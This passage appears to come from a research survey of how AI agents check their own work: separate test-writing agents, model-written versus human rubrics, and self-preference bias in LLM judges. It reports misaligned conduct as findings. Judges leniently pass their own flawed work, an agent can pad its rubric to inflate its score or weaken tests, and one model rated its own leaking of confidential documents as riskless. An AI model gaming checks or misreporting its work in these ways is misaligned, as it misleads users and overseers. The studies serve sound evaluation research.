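The Test agent happened to test a case that the Repair agent had missed, and the Repair agent could not remove that test to make its patch pass.

#### When the tests help and when they do harm

ExecCritic's main experiments used Qwen-3.5-35B, a fairly small model, for both agents. To measure the quality of the tests, the researchers ran each one on the buggy code and on the code after the developers' fix. Let $B = 1$ if the test fails on the buggy code and $G = 1$ if it passes on the fixed code, with both otherwise 0. A test is valid if

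$$Q = B \times G = 1$$

The researchers call the share of issues with a valid test "Base-to-Gold success". The harness checks only $B$, because in real use there is no developers' fix to compare with. The table shows Base-to-Gold success next to the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the Repair agent resolved, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the test | Issues with a valid test | Resolved, untrained Repair agent | Resolved, trained Repair agent |
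|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The Repair agent did 3.9 points worse than with no tests when the tests came from the same untrained model, and 4.1 points better when they came from the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Having a separate agent write the tests therefore doesn't guarantee better results, and can make them worse if the test writer is weak.

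The harm must come almost entirely from false failures, because when a correct first patch fails a wrong test, the Repair agent may keep revising until it has broken the code. A wrong first patch that passes a weak test does no extra harm, since the harness would have submitted the same patch without any test. The drop of 3.9 points is a net loss of about 20 of the 500 issues, after counting any patches that the feedback improved. Shinn and colleagues preferred false failures to false passes because the agent can still overrule a wrong test. The Repair agent had that chance too, but apparently didn't use it often enough.

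The bill-splitter shows how a wrong test gets past the harness. The original equal-shares test would not, because the buggy function passes it. But suppose the Test agent reads the complaint about a missing cent as a request to round every share up:

```python
assert split_bill(100.00, 3) == [33.34, 33.34, 33.34]
```

This test fails on the buggy function, so the harness accepts and freezes it. A correct patch that returns 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33 also fails, and the Repair agent then has five chances to change it into a function that collects two cents too many. Failing on buggy code proves only that the test's expected result differs from the current behaviour.

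Preventing an agent from changing a test makes sense when the test is more likely to be correct than the patch. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini solved 78.2% of the functions in their study when it could change its own tests and 70.1% when it couldn't. However, an agent that can change a test can also weaken it.

#### Training the two agents

The researchers trained the Test agent in two stages on issues from a separate collection called SWE-ReBench. First, it learned to imitate 5,000 recorded runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This raised the share of issues with a valid test from 22.2% to 39.6%, and doubling the number of recordings brought no further gain. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. This raised the share to 62.2%.

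Validity alone would be a poor reward, because a valid test can still be too narrow or too lenient. The researchers therefore also ran each test on up to eight patches that they already knew to be right or wrong, and calculated its balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of right patches that pass} + \text{share of wrong patches that fail})$$

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | −0.2 |
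| Test passes on the buggy code or fails on the fixed code | 0 |
| Valid test, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Valid test, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Valid test, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Suppose the developers' fix for the bill-splitter gives the odd cent to the first diner. A test that requires exactly 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33 is valid, but it rejects a patch that gives the odd cent to the last diner. If two of four correct patches give it to the last diner, and all four wrong patches lose the cent, the balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and the reward is 0.2. A test that only checks that the shares add up to 100.00 accepts all four correct patches, rejects all four wrong ones and earns 1.0. The reward thus discourages tests that invent requirements as well as tests that miss them, as far as the sample patches reveal these faults.

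The researchers gave the Repair agent feedback from one official test for each training issue. A patch earned 0.1 if it failed that test and 0.2 if it passed it but not the full official set. Passing the full set earned 1.0 after a revision and 1.5 on the first attempt. The higher first-attempt reward was meant to keep the agent from submitting a careless patch and waiting for feedback. Without it, the agent resolved 66.4% of the issues on the first attempt instead of 68.3%, and 71.4% after revision instead of 72.6%.

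With both agents trained, the system scored 72.6%, which is 11.4 points more than the untrained Repair agent scored without tests. Training the Repair agent accounted for 7.1 of those points, bringing its score without tests to 68.3%, and the trained Test agent's tests added the other 4.3.

That 4.3-point gain also required extra computation. The Test agent has to explore the project and write a test for every issue, and the 120 runs that went on to revision took 13 more turns on average. ExecCritic does not compare this setup with a Repair agent that gets the same computation but no test, and uses it, for example, to write several patches and choose among them. Such an agent might achieve some of the same gain.

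#### Limits of a separate test

Even valid tests often leave out part of what an issue requires. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a valid test for 87.8% of the issues, but its tests improved the untrained Repair agent only half as much as the hidden tests did. When GPT-5.6 wrote both the tests and the repairs, its tests raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, they raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while feedback from the hidden tests raised it to 73.4%.

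The researchers suggest that Pro issues involve more separate behaviours, since each has an average of 14.4 hidden tests that must go from failing to passing, compared with 3.0 on Verified. The Test agent concentrates on one behaviour per issue, so it may never test the others. Another reason could be that the models memorised the fixes in SWE-bench Verified, as OpenAI found earlier models had.

The trained Test agent's success rate also varied by programming language. After training on Python alone, it wrote valid tests for 66.7% of Rust issues and 58.3% of C++ issues, but only 26.1% of C issues and 2.4% of Java issues.

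The researchers call the two agents independent because the Test agent never sees the patch and the Repair agent can't edit the test. They acknowledge that the agents can still misread an issue in the same way, and in the trained system both started as the same Qwen model. If both overlook the empty list, the first patch passes and the harness submits it.

ExecCritic also never compares its Test agent with a Repair agent that writes its own test and has the harness freeze it. Its results show how much test quality matters, but not how much it helps to have a different agent write the test. Konstantinou's comparison comes closer to measuring this, since the same model caught more faults when it wrote tests in a new conversation. But its tasks were self-contained programming problems, not bug reports in large projects.

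## How close do rubrics written by models come to rubrics written by people?

An agent often writes its own rubric for work that has no tests to run, such as a cover letter. To find out how good these rubrics are, researchers have had the same judge compare answers using a model's rubric and then a human one. On pairs of answers chosen to be difficult, most judges pick the better answer less than 60% of the time with a rubric they wrote themselves and more than 80% of the time with a human one.

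### How a model writes a rubric

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) publish the instructions they used to make a model write and apply its own rubric. The instructions amount to four steps, and the model sees no answer until the last one.

1. Parse the task. The model works out what kind of task it is, what form the answer should take and which constraints the request states.
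2. Sketch a good answer. The model outlines what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to go wrong.
3. Write the items. The model turns this into four to seven yes-or-no questions, each of which checks one thing and makes sense on its own.
4. Score. A judge marks each answer as passing or failing every item. If there are two answers to compare, it also names the better one.

If a model sketches equal shares for the bill-splitter at step 2, it may list zero diners as a likely failure, but it will not write a rubric item about the missing cent.

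Some rubrics also give each item a weight. In Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, critical items count 5, major items 3 and minor items 1. If $v_k(y)$ is 1 when answer $y$ passes item $k$ and 0 when it fails, and $w_k$ is the item's weight, the score is

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, v_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric has one critical item (the shares add up to the bill) worth 5 points and two minor items worth 1 point each. A function that fails only the critical item scores 2/7, or 29%. With equal weights it would score 67%, so choosing the weights is part of specifying what the user wanted.

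TICK, a 2024 system by Jonathan Cook and others, was an early version of the method. TICK has a language model write a checklist for each instruction and then grade answers with it. Later researchers use TICK as a baseline.

### One judge, three rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) makes the most direct comparison. (This is a different Zhang from the one who studied ratings of research ideas.) The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections, where people had already marked the better answer in each pair. The requests cover general chat, coding, science and maths, instruction following and safety.

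Nine practitioners and PhD candidates wrote the human rubrics. For each request, two annotators worked independently without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their drafts and kept only the items they agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items. Some items come straight from the request, and others are requirements the user left unsaid. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes.

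Each judge then chose between the two answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric, while everything else stayed the same. The table shows how often each judge chose the answer people had preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
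| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek gained 19 points from writing its own rubric, but the other six judges gained only 2 to 7. Replacing a judge's own rubric with the human-written one added another 22 to 28 points, and the stronger models gained almost as much from the change as the weaker ones.

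The gap is smallest on instruction-following tasks, where the request states its constraints explicitly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.2% on these tasks with its own rubrics and 85.5% with the human ones. On safety tasks, it scored 25.3% with its own rubrics and 91.3% with the human ones, because its own tended to reward complying with harmful requests, while the human ones required a refusal. Safety tasks make up only 7% of the pairs, so they account for less than 5 of the 27 points that separate the two kinds of rubric overall.

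More computation did not help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per request instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. Having the models refine their rubrics changed the results by a point or less. Adding items picked at random from the human rubric raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from around 57% to 75.4% with two items and 85.3% with up to eight.

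Zhang and colleagues also had two people judge 100 of the pairs, to check whether the judge was the problem. The two people chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini chose it 83% and 54% of the time on the same pairs, so its rubrics led to worse judgments whether people or the model applied them.

### Two requests that needed an objection

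In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles all cases. SQL and MongoDB organise data so differently that no realistic program could do this. The human rubric requires the answer to say so, define which queries it supports, and provide code for those. The model's rubric requires the code to handle all cases. It also requires a particular code library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

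The first answer is a partial converter presented as handling everything. The second explains that a full converter isn't feasible and offers one for a limited set of queries. The second answer scores higher on the human rubric, but the first scores higher on the model's. The model's rubric omits a requirement (honesty about the limits) and includes made-up ones (the library and the pattern), so it wrongly passes the first answer and wrongly fails the second.

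The other example is the request "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which gives no interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing information, ask for it and avoid calculating from guesses. The model's rubric requires only a correct calculation under the answer's own assumptions, so only the answer that assumes 3% passes.

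The total depends heavily on the guess. At 3% a year, a single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years, and at 5% to about 519,000. If the user meant 120,000 every year, the total at 3% is about 5.7 million. The human rubric is still debatable, because some users would have liked a clearly labelled estimate along with the question. For an agent that can't ask, a better criterion might require the report to state every assumption and show how the total changes with it.

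### How much of the human rubric does the model find?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists item by item. Suppose the human rubric has $M$ items and the model's has $K$. If $H$ of the human items match at least one of the model's, and $U$ of the model's items match no human item, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{H}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{U}{K}$$

Two rubric items match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Across five methods of generating rubrics, recall ranged from 26.3% for TICK to 53.8% for CheckEval, which starts from general criteria that people selected. The hallucination rate ranged from 54.1% to 76.2%.

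The first measure is meant to capture missed requirements and the second invented ones. But "hallucination" is a misleading name, because the rate counts every item that is not on the human list, even sensible ones. If a model's rubric includes a check that the bill-splitter handles zero diners and the annotators did not think of that, the check counts as a hallucination.

Length alone also almost guarantees that a long list will have a high rate of unmatched items. OpenRubric, one method, averaged 15.4 items per list. Even if five of those perfectly matched a typical five-item human rubric, the other ten would give a rate of about 68%, not far below the 72.6% it actually got. Length doesn't explain TICK's rate of 74.1%, because its lists averaged only 6.3 items and could have had a rate close to 20%.

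A separate check suggests that invented requirements are much rarer than these rates imply. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate from 1 to 5 how necessary each item was to the request. It gave the lowest rating, for items that are irrelevant or made up, to 17.9% of the models' items and 10.1% of the human ones. The models' items were also more often extremely rigid about wording or format (12.8% against 7.7%). Because the rater is also a language model, its ratings may favor the kinds of items that other models write, so the true difference could be larger.

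Recall depends heavily on the definition of a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared models' rubrics with physicians' rubrics from HealthBench, the set of health questions mentioned earlier. For the same rubrics, its measure of overlap, which combines recall with the share of the model's items that match, was around 0.5 under one set of matching instructions and as low as 0.1 under a stricter set.

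#### The missing comparison between people

Whether a recall of 53.8% is poor depends on how much of one person's rubric another person would write. RubricBench had the data to measure this, since two annotators drafted a rubric for every request, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how similar the drafts were. They do report that a person and the matching software agreed on 79% of a sample of items, but that figure covers only judgments of whether two given items match.

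No study covered here measures how much people agree on what belongs in a rubric. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, but they were grading the same work with the same finished rubric, and its items were objective checks such as computed values and required fields. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts and lay users write different criteria, which suggests that people agree much less about what a rubric should include.

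Combining the annotators' drafts into one rubric also puts the models at a disadvantage. If only one annotator thought of an item, the reviewer probably dropped it, and a model that proposes the same item is then marked as hallucinating.

### How far does the accuracy gap hold up?

The judges' accuracy is better evidence than recall, because a rubric can lead a judge to the right choice without matching anyone's wording. The weakness of the accuracy measure is the choice of pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs that were difficult in at least one of three ways: the request had many requirements, stated or unstated; the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone; or language models acting as judges had made at least two kinds of reasoning error.

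This selection explains how GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek could do worse than a coin toss. A judge that favors long, polished answers will be wrong more often than right on pairs selected so that this preference leads to the wrong choice. The selection also means the percentages do not apply to ordinary work. On three benchmarks without this selection, where the pairs are easier, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% with no rubric but only 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself.

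Even on RubricBench, the benefit of a self-written rubric depends on the prompts. Sun and colleagues reran the benchmark with their own instructions and found that GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric, 16 points more than in the original study, and 51.8% with a self-written one. Five judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with one. GPT-5.4, a newer model than any in the original table, scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with one.

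Human rubrics still did better than the model's own after the change of prompts. In Sun and colleagues' version, GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with the human ones. The human rubrics had two authors, a reviewer and some testing against sample answers, while the model wrote its rubric in a single attempt. But letting models sample and refine more rubrics had not improved the results, so extra effort of that kind would probably not have closed the gap.

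### When the rubric is right and the judge is wrong

Judges using rubrics written by people still got at least 15% of the pairs wrong. Part of this error comes from disagreement about the answers themselves, since people using the same rubrics got 8% wrong in the smaller trial. The rest comes from how the judges apply the rubric items, and Zhang and colleagues give examples of this.

One request was about the spacing of planets in a program, and the rubric required a complete replacement for the function that generates the planets. The judge noted that the second answer lacked one but chose it anyway because its explanation was better, treating an essential item as something that good writing could make up for.

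In another case, the rubric required a screenplay about a real quarterback from the NFL, the American football league. One answer was a screenplay about a fictional player. The other named a real player but placed him in college football, and was not a screenplay. The judge noted that both failed the NFL requirement, then chose the first answer because it met four of the five items. Counting items this way treats a minor item as equal to an essential one. Weighting the items or making some mandatory could prevent this.

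Sometimes a rubric can't decide between two answers. In one case, both answers to a question about drinking water passed every item, so the judge added its own criterion, healthy hydration habits, and used it to pick a winner. That is understandable, since the judge had to choose. An agent checking only one piece of work would have stopped once every item passed and reported success.

An agent can make these errors when it writes a rubric and then also apply the rubric loosely. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, judges often failed to change their verdict when the criterion was reversed.

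### Learning criteria from people's choices

Sun and colleagues argue that models write poor rubrics because their criteria describe good answers in general ("clear", "complete"), while a useful criterion has to separate two answers of nearly equal quality. Their system, Support Vector Rubrics, learns its criteria from 36,591 pairs of answers in which one had been preferred. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that the preferred answer meets better than the other. The system collects these in a bank and learns a weight for each. It then looks for pairs it still gets wrong or nearly wrong, has a model write new, plausible but inferior answers to the same requests, and adds criteria that show these answers are worse. After three rounds, the bank holds 1,024 criteria.

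For a new request $x$ with answers $a$ and $b$, the system calculates

$$F(x,a,b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is positive if $a$ does better than $b$ on criterion $i$ and negative if it does worse, $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to this request. The system picks the six criteria with the highest combined weight before processing either answer, then rates $a$ higher if $F$ is above zero.

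Using this bank raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on RubricBench from 59.0% to 82.8%, 0.3 points below its score with human rubrics. Four other judges scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the same bank, so the result does not depend on one model.

The system still doesn't write the same rubrics as people. Its rubrics and the human ones led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. When Sun and colleagues kept the six selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy dropped to 64.3%. When they kept only the highest-weighted criterion for each request, accuracy was still 81.5%. One criterion can't describe what a task requires, so most of the benefit seems to come from the system having learned which kinds of answer people prefer.

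Sun and colleagues' counts of how often the system used each criterion support the same conclusion. Across the whole benchmark, it selected criteria about code 32 times and criteria about safety 14,603 times, although code makes up 24% of the pairs and safety 7%. It still chose correctly on 83.4% of the coding pairs. The training pairs also came from HelpSteer3, one of the sources of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text, but both sets may still reflect the preferences of the people who labelled HelpSteer3.

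When a user asked for help polishing a graduate-school self-introduction, the system wrongly ranked a tidy list of suggestions above the revised text, which an item in the human rubric required. When a user pasted 29 numbers without explanation, the system wrongly ranked a confident calculation above a question about what they were, as the model's rubric did in the savings example. Human rubrics also fail at times. For a request for a short email reply, the human rubric rewarded a longer message that raised topics the user had not asked for.

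### Borrowing rubrics from similar requests

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tried a simpler remedy. Before the model writes a rubric for a health question, the system finds 20 similar questions in HealthBench and shows the model the rubrics that physicians wrote for them. The model was Qwen3-14B, a small model, and the test used 300 questions.

| | No examples | Rubrics from similar questions |
|---|---|---|
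| Physicians' items missed | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Model's items with no match | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Pairs of model's items that overlap | 12.6% | 17.0% |
| Rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The last row shows how similarly the two kinds of rubric ranked a set of answers, using the better of two versions of the system. A score of 1 would mean the same order. Using rubrics from randomly chosen questions as examples gave 0.47, so about a third of the gain came simply from seeing examples. Training the model directly on physicians' rubrics gave 0.46.

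In one case, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards telling her to arrange an urgent transfer with the staff, and to raise her hips if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby. It deducts points for suggesting manoeuvres she could not perform on herself. Without examples, the model wrote general items about urgency and warning signs. With examples, it added practical preparations for the transfer, but it also covered some points twice, once as a reward and once as a penalty.

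A more basic fault in the version written without examples is that five of its ten items deduct points for good behaviour. One takes four points from an answer that "does not downplay the urgency". A judge that took this literally would mark down careful answers. Similar errors in other rubrics may help explain why the average score under these rubrics was slightly below zero, compared with 0.37 under the physicians'. One of the 12 items written with examples has the same fault.

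Retrieval requires a collection of rubrics written by people for similar tasks. A hospital or a law firm might build one, but an agent given an unusual task will find few relevant rubrics.

Tkachenko and colleagues use sample answers instead of human rubrics. Their system drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose items a stronger model's answers pass more often than a weaker model's do. It then adds items for anything missing and removes those that favour the weaker model or that an evasive answer could pass. They report that the resulting scores agree with expert rubrics 9% better than those of the best alternative, in a comparison that included an agent free to build its rubric in any way. The method relies on the stronger model giving better answers. If both models split the restaurant bill into three shares of 33.33, comparing their answers won't reveal the missing cent, and the system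 will find it only in a later review, if at all.

### Does passing the model's rubric make the work better?

An agent in a loop uses its rubric as a target and revises the work until every item passes. Skalnes and colleagues tested whether this brings the work closer to what experts want, using models from 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each wrote rubrics from the questions alone. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited each answer as little as possible so that it passed every item on a model's rubric, and a judge scored it again with the physicians' rubric. The measure is

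$$Q^{+} = \frac{\text{expert items passed after the edit} - \text{expert items passed before}}{\text{expert items failed before}}$$

If an answer fails four of the physicians' items and the edit fixes one of them without breaking anything else, $Q^{+}$ is 0.25. Qwen's rubrics led to no improvement, while Opus 5's led to a small but statistically significant one.

The opposite edit had a much bigger effect. When GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answers so that they failed the model's rubric, they also no longer met many of the items in the physicians' rubric. A rubric written by a model can therefore be used to detect when work has got worse, but meeting it is weak evidence that the work has improved.

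Part of this asymmetry may come from the first drafts. A strong model's answer probably already contains most of what another model would think to ask for, so the physicians' items it still fails are largely the ones that models overlook. Making an answer fail a whole list of items also damages it a lot, and any sensible rubric would detect some of that damage. Neither explanation solves the problem for an agent that writes its own rubrics, because the same model also writes its drafts.

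### Writing the rubric before or after seeing the answer

RubricBench's annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, to keep the answers from influencing the criteria. The system in *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead reads the question and the answer together, then writes a rubric for that answer. These rubrics average 8.4 items, each scored from 0 to 5. For each item, a second model writes a score, a reason, a suggested change and a revised answer.

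A model that sees the answer can write a rubric that names specific faults. Given `[33.33, 33.33, 33.33]`, it might add up the shares and notice the missing cent, which it had overlooked when it had only the word "fairly". In a blind comparison on 240 answers to maths and reasoning questions, raters gave rubrics written this way 3.97 out of 5 for relevance and 4.24 for covering the likely faults, compared with 3.33 and 4.03 for a fixed list of nine general items.

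That comparison does not show when a rubric should be written. The fixed list was the same for every question, so the raters may have been rewarding items that fit the question, which a rubric written beforehand could also have. Du and colleagues report that 73% of the revised answers improved and 7% got worse, but these figures are hard to interpret because GPT-5 scored the answers on the same item that had prompted the revision. Skalnes and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that an outside expert would see as much improvement.

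Writing the rubric after the answer is riskier when the same agent writes both. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, seeing an output helped people notice its faults but did not help models do so. An agent may also be too generous towards its own work, and can then raise its score without improving the work. For example, if a draft passes three of five items and the agent adds five more that describe what the draft already does, the score rises from 60% to 80%.

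An agent can guard against this by saving its first list before it starts work and marking any item it adds later. It should fix any fault that a late item exposes, but it should not count late items that the draft already passes towards the score.

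## Does an agent hold its own work to its own criteria?

An agent can save its checklist before it starts work and still let bad work through when it checks the items. A unit test passes or fails when the computer runs it, but a language model has to judge whether the work meets a rubric item, and it is often the same model that did the work. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models passed some of their own failures that they would have caught in other circumstances. Researchers disagree about how much of this is favouritism.

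### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) includes the prompts used in the study. The simplest contains a conversation, one rubric item, and an instruction to return a field called `criteria_met`, which should be true only if the answer meets every part of the item. The model produces its verdict by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so it returns "true" or "false" even when it has little basis for either.

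With other prompts, the judge gives verdicts on all the items at once, gives a single overall score, or picks the better of two answers. None of these prompts involves running code, so a judge given the item "Do the shares add up to the bill?" has to do the addition itself.

Suppose the item is instead "Is the split fair?" and the bill-splitter returns three shares of 33.33. The judge may pass the answer because it resembles what the judge would have written, a tendency called self-preference. It may also pass it because the function appears earlier in the same conversation as the judge's own work, and the judge sticks to that choice. Or it may interpret "fair" loosely enough to ignore a missing cent. Using another company's model would help with self-preference, and a fresh conversation would stop the judge from sticking to an earlier choice, but the vague item would still need rewriting.

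### Does a model favour its own answers?

Self-preference became a standard concern after *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models judge news summaries. GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries, and recognising one's own text was correlated with favouring it. But a strong model ought to prefer its own answers to a weak model's, because they are better, so a study of bias has to separate it from quality.

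Pombal and colleagues did this by looking only at failures. For a judge $J$ and a model $G$ that wrote the answers, they define the overestimation rate as

$$O(J,G) = \frac{\text{items that } G\text{'s answers fail and } J \text{ marks as met}}{\text{items that } G\text{'s answers fail}}$$

They then divide the judge's rate on its own answers, $O(J,J)$, by its average rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

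The researchers tested 12 models as both writers and judges. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they turned 5,685 tests into rubric items and asked the judges to predict, without running anything, whether the code would pass. In HealthBench, where no program can determine the right verdict, they used the majority vote of five models as the reference.

| Judge | Correct verdicts, LiveCodeBench | Self-preference ratio, LiveCodeBench | Self-preference ratio, HealthBench |
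|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 implies that it wrongly passed at most 5% of the unrelated models' failures, because no rate can exceed 100%. With a rate that low, the ratio can reach 20 even if GPT-5 passed fewer than half of its own failures.

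GPT-5 also fails mainly on hard problems, where any judge would struggle to spot its mistakes. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all 12 judges got the verdicts right. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in each of the two hardest groups with data and 7 in the next. For GPT-OSS-120B, the ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which could be chance.

This control does not rule out another explanation. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem when it writes the code, it will probably misunderstand it the same way when it grades. Other models make different mistakes, which GPT-5 can detect, so GPT-5's ratio rises without any favouritism.

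The items in a third benchmark, IFEval, are simple instructions such as "no commas", which are harder to misunderstand. Eleven of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1 on IFEval, but the ratio was reliably above 1 for only two of them.

#### Comparing equally wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, came closer to isolating favouritism. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and found wrong answers to the same questions by other models. The judge then compared each wrong answer with the same better answer. If $s(a, r)$ is the probability that the judge votes for answer $a$ over the better answer $r$, the self-preference on one question is

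$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer}, r) - s(\text{other wrong answer}, r)$$

On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning on average, only 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers a 28% chance, slightly less than it gave other models'. Over 37,448 comparisons with 16 models, controlling for how a model judges other models' wrong answers removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

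The 2024 finding about summaries did not hold up. When GPT-4's own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 supported it 18 to 23 points less than similarly inferior summaries by other models.

The 89.6% figure sometimes understates the remaining bias. It is an average of relative reductions, some of which exceeded 100% because the judge preferred the other model's answer. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on multiple-choice questions, and larger models generally kept more of the bias than smaller ones. Only a few of the models are newer than 2024.

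Newer judges also favour their own answers less than it appears from their raw scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores ten judges gave their own answers with the scores they gave other models' answers. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored their own significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored their own significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

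Some studies keep the answer fixed and change the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts independent "gold" scores from the scores a model gives its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the average rank from outside judges. These methods cancel out differences in quality, but if a model tends to write in a certain style, such as long bulleted lists, and also scores that style highly in any answer, they count this as self-preference. That is still a problem for an agent that grades itself, because the grade then adds little information about what the user would like.

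A false pass harms the user just as much whether it comes from favouritism or from a mistake the judge can't see. The cause matters when choosing another judge, because a judge that is equally weak at the task may miss the same mistake. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without removing it, and that including accurate judges mattered more than including judges from different families.

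### Grading work that is still in the conversation

Even the same model can grade the same work differently depending on where the work appears. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and then rate whether each patch was correct, in three ways:

- In a new conversation, where the patch appeared in the user's message.
- In a later turn of the conversation, where the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply.
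- In the same reply as the patch.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated patches that passed the hidden tests from patches that failed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was 0.99 for ratings given in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same reply. Ratings rose most for wrong patches, where leniency is most harmful because it produces false passes.

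When another model wrote the patch, its position in the conversation hardly mattered, and AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-grading agent on a fixed set of patches by other models would therefore miss the problem.

In another test, the researchers planted code comments that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Reversals in the other direction, with the higher risk rating given after the action, were 5 to 10 times rarer.

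Simply stating who had written a patch moved the average rating by at most about half a point out of ten. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that such labels do bias judges, so the effect of wording may depend on the task. Khullar and colleagues found clearer evidence for the effect of a fresh conversation, which supports Anthropic's advice to give reviewers fresh context, even if the reviewer is the same model.

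These experiments used single actions and models no newer than GPT-5, so they don't show how large the effect is after hours of work. An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for judging patches by reading them, so this set of patches was probably easy to separate. The drop could be larger or smaller on a more ordinary set.

Having the judge think for longer does not reliably reduce its bias toward its own work. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a larger reasoning budget, and Pombal and colleagues found none on IFEval. Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step, which reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models.

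### Vague items

Leniency also depends on the wording and subject of the item. Pombal and colleagues modelled which HealthBench items judges wrongly passed, allowing for each judge's leniency and each question's difficulty. Self-preference was stronger for items about communication and emergency referrals than for items about accuracy, and it was comparatively weak for items that check whether an answer followed its instructions. Self-preference was also stronger for items that penalise a fault than for items that reward a strength.

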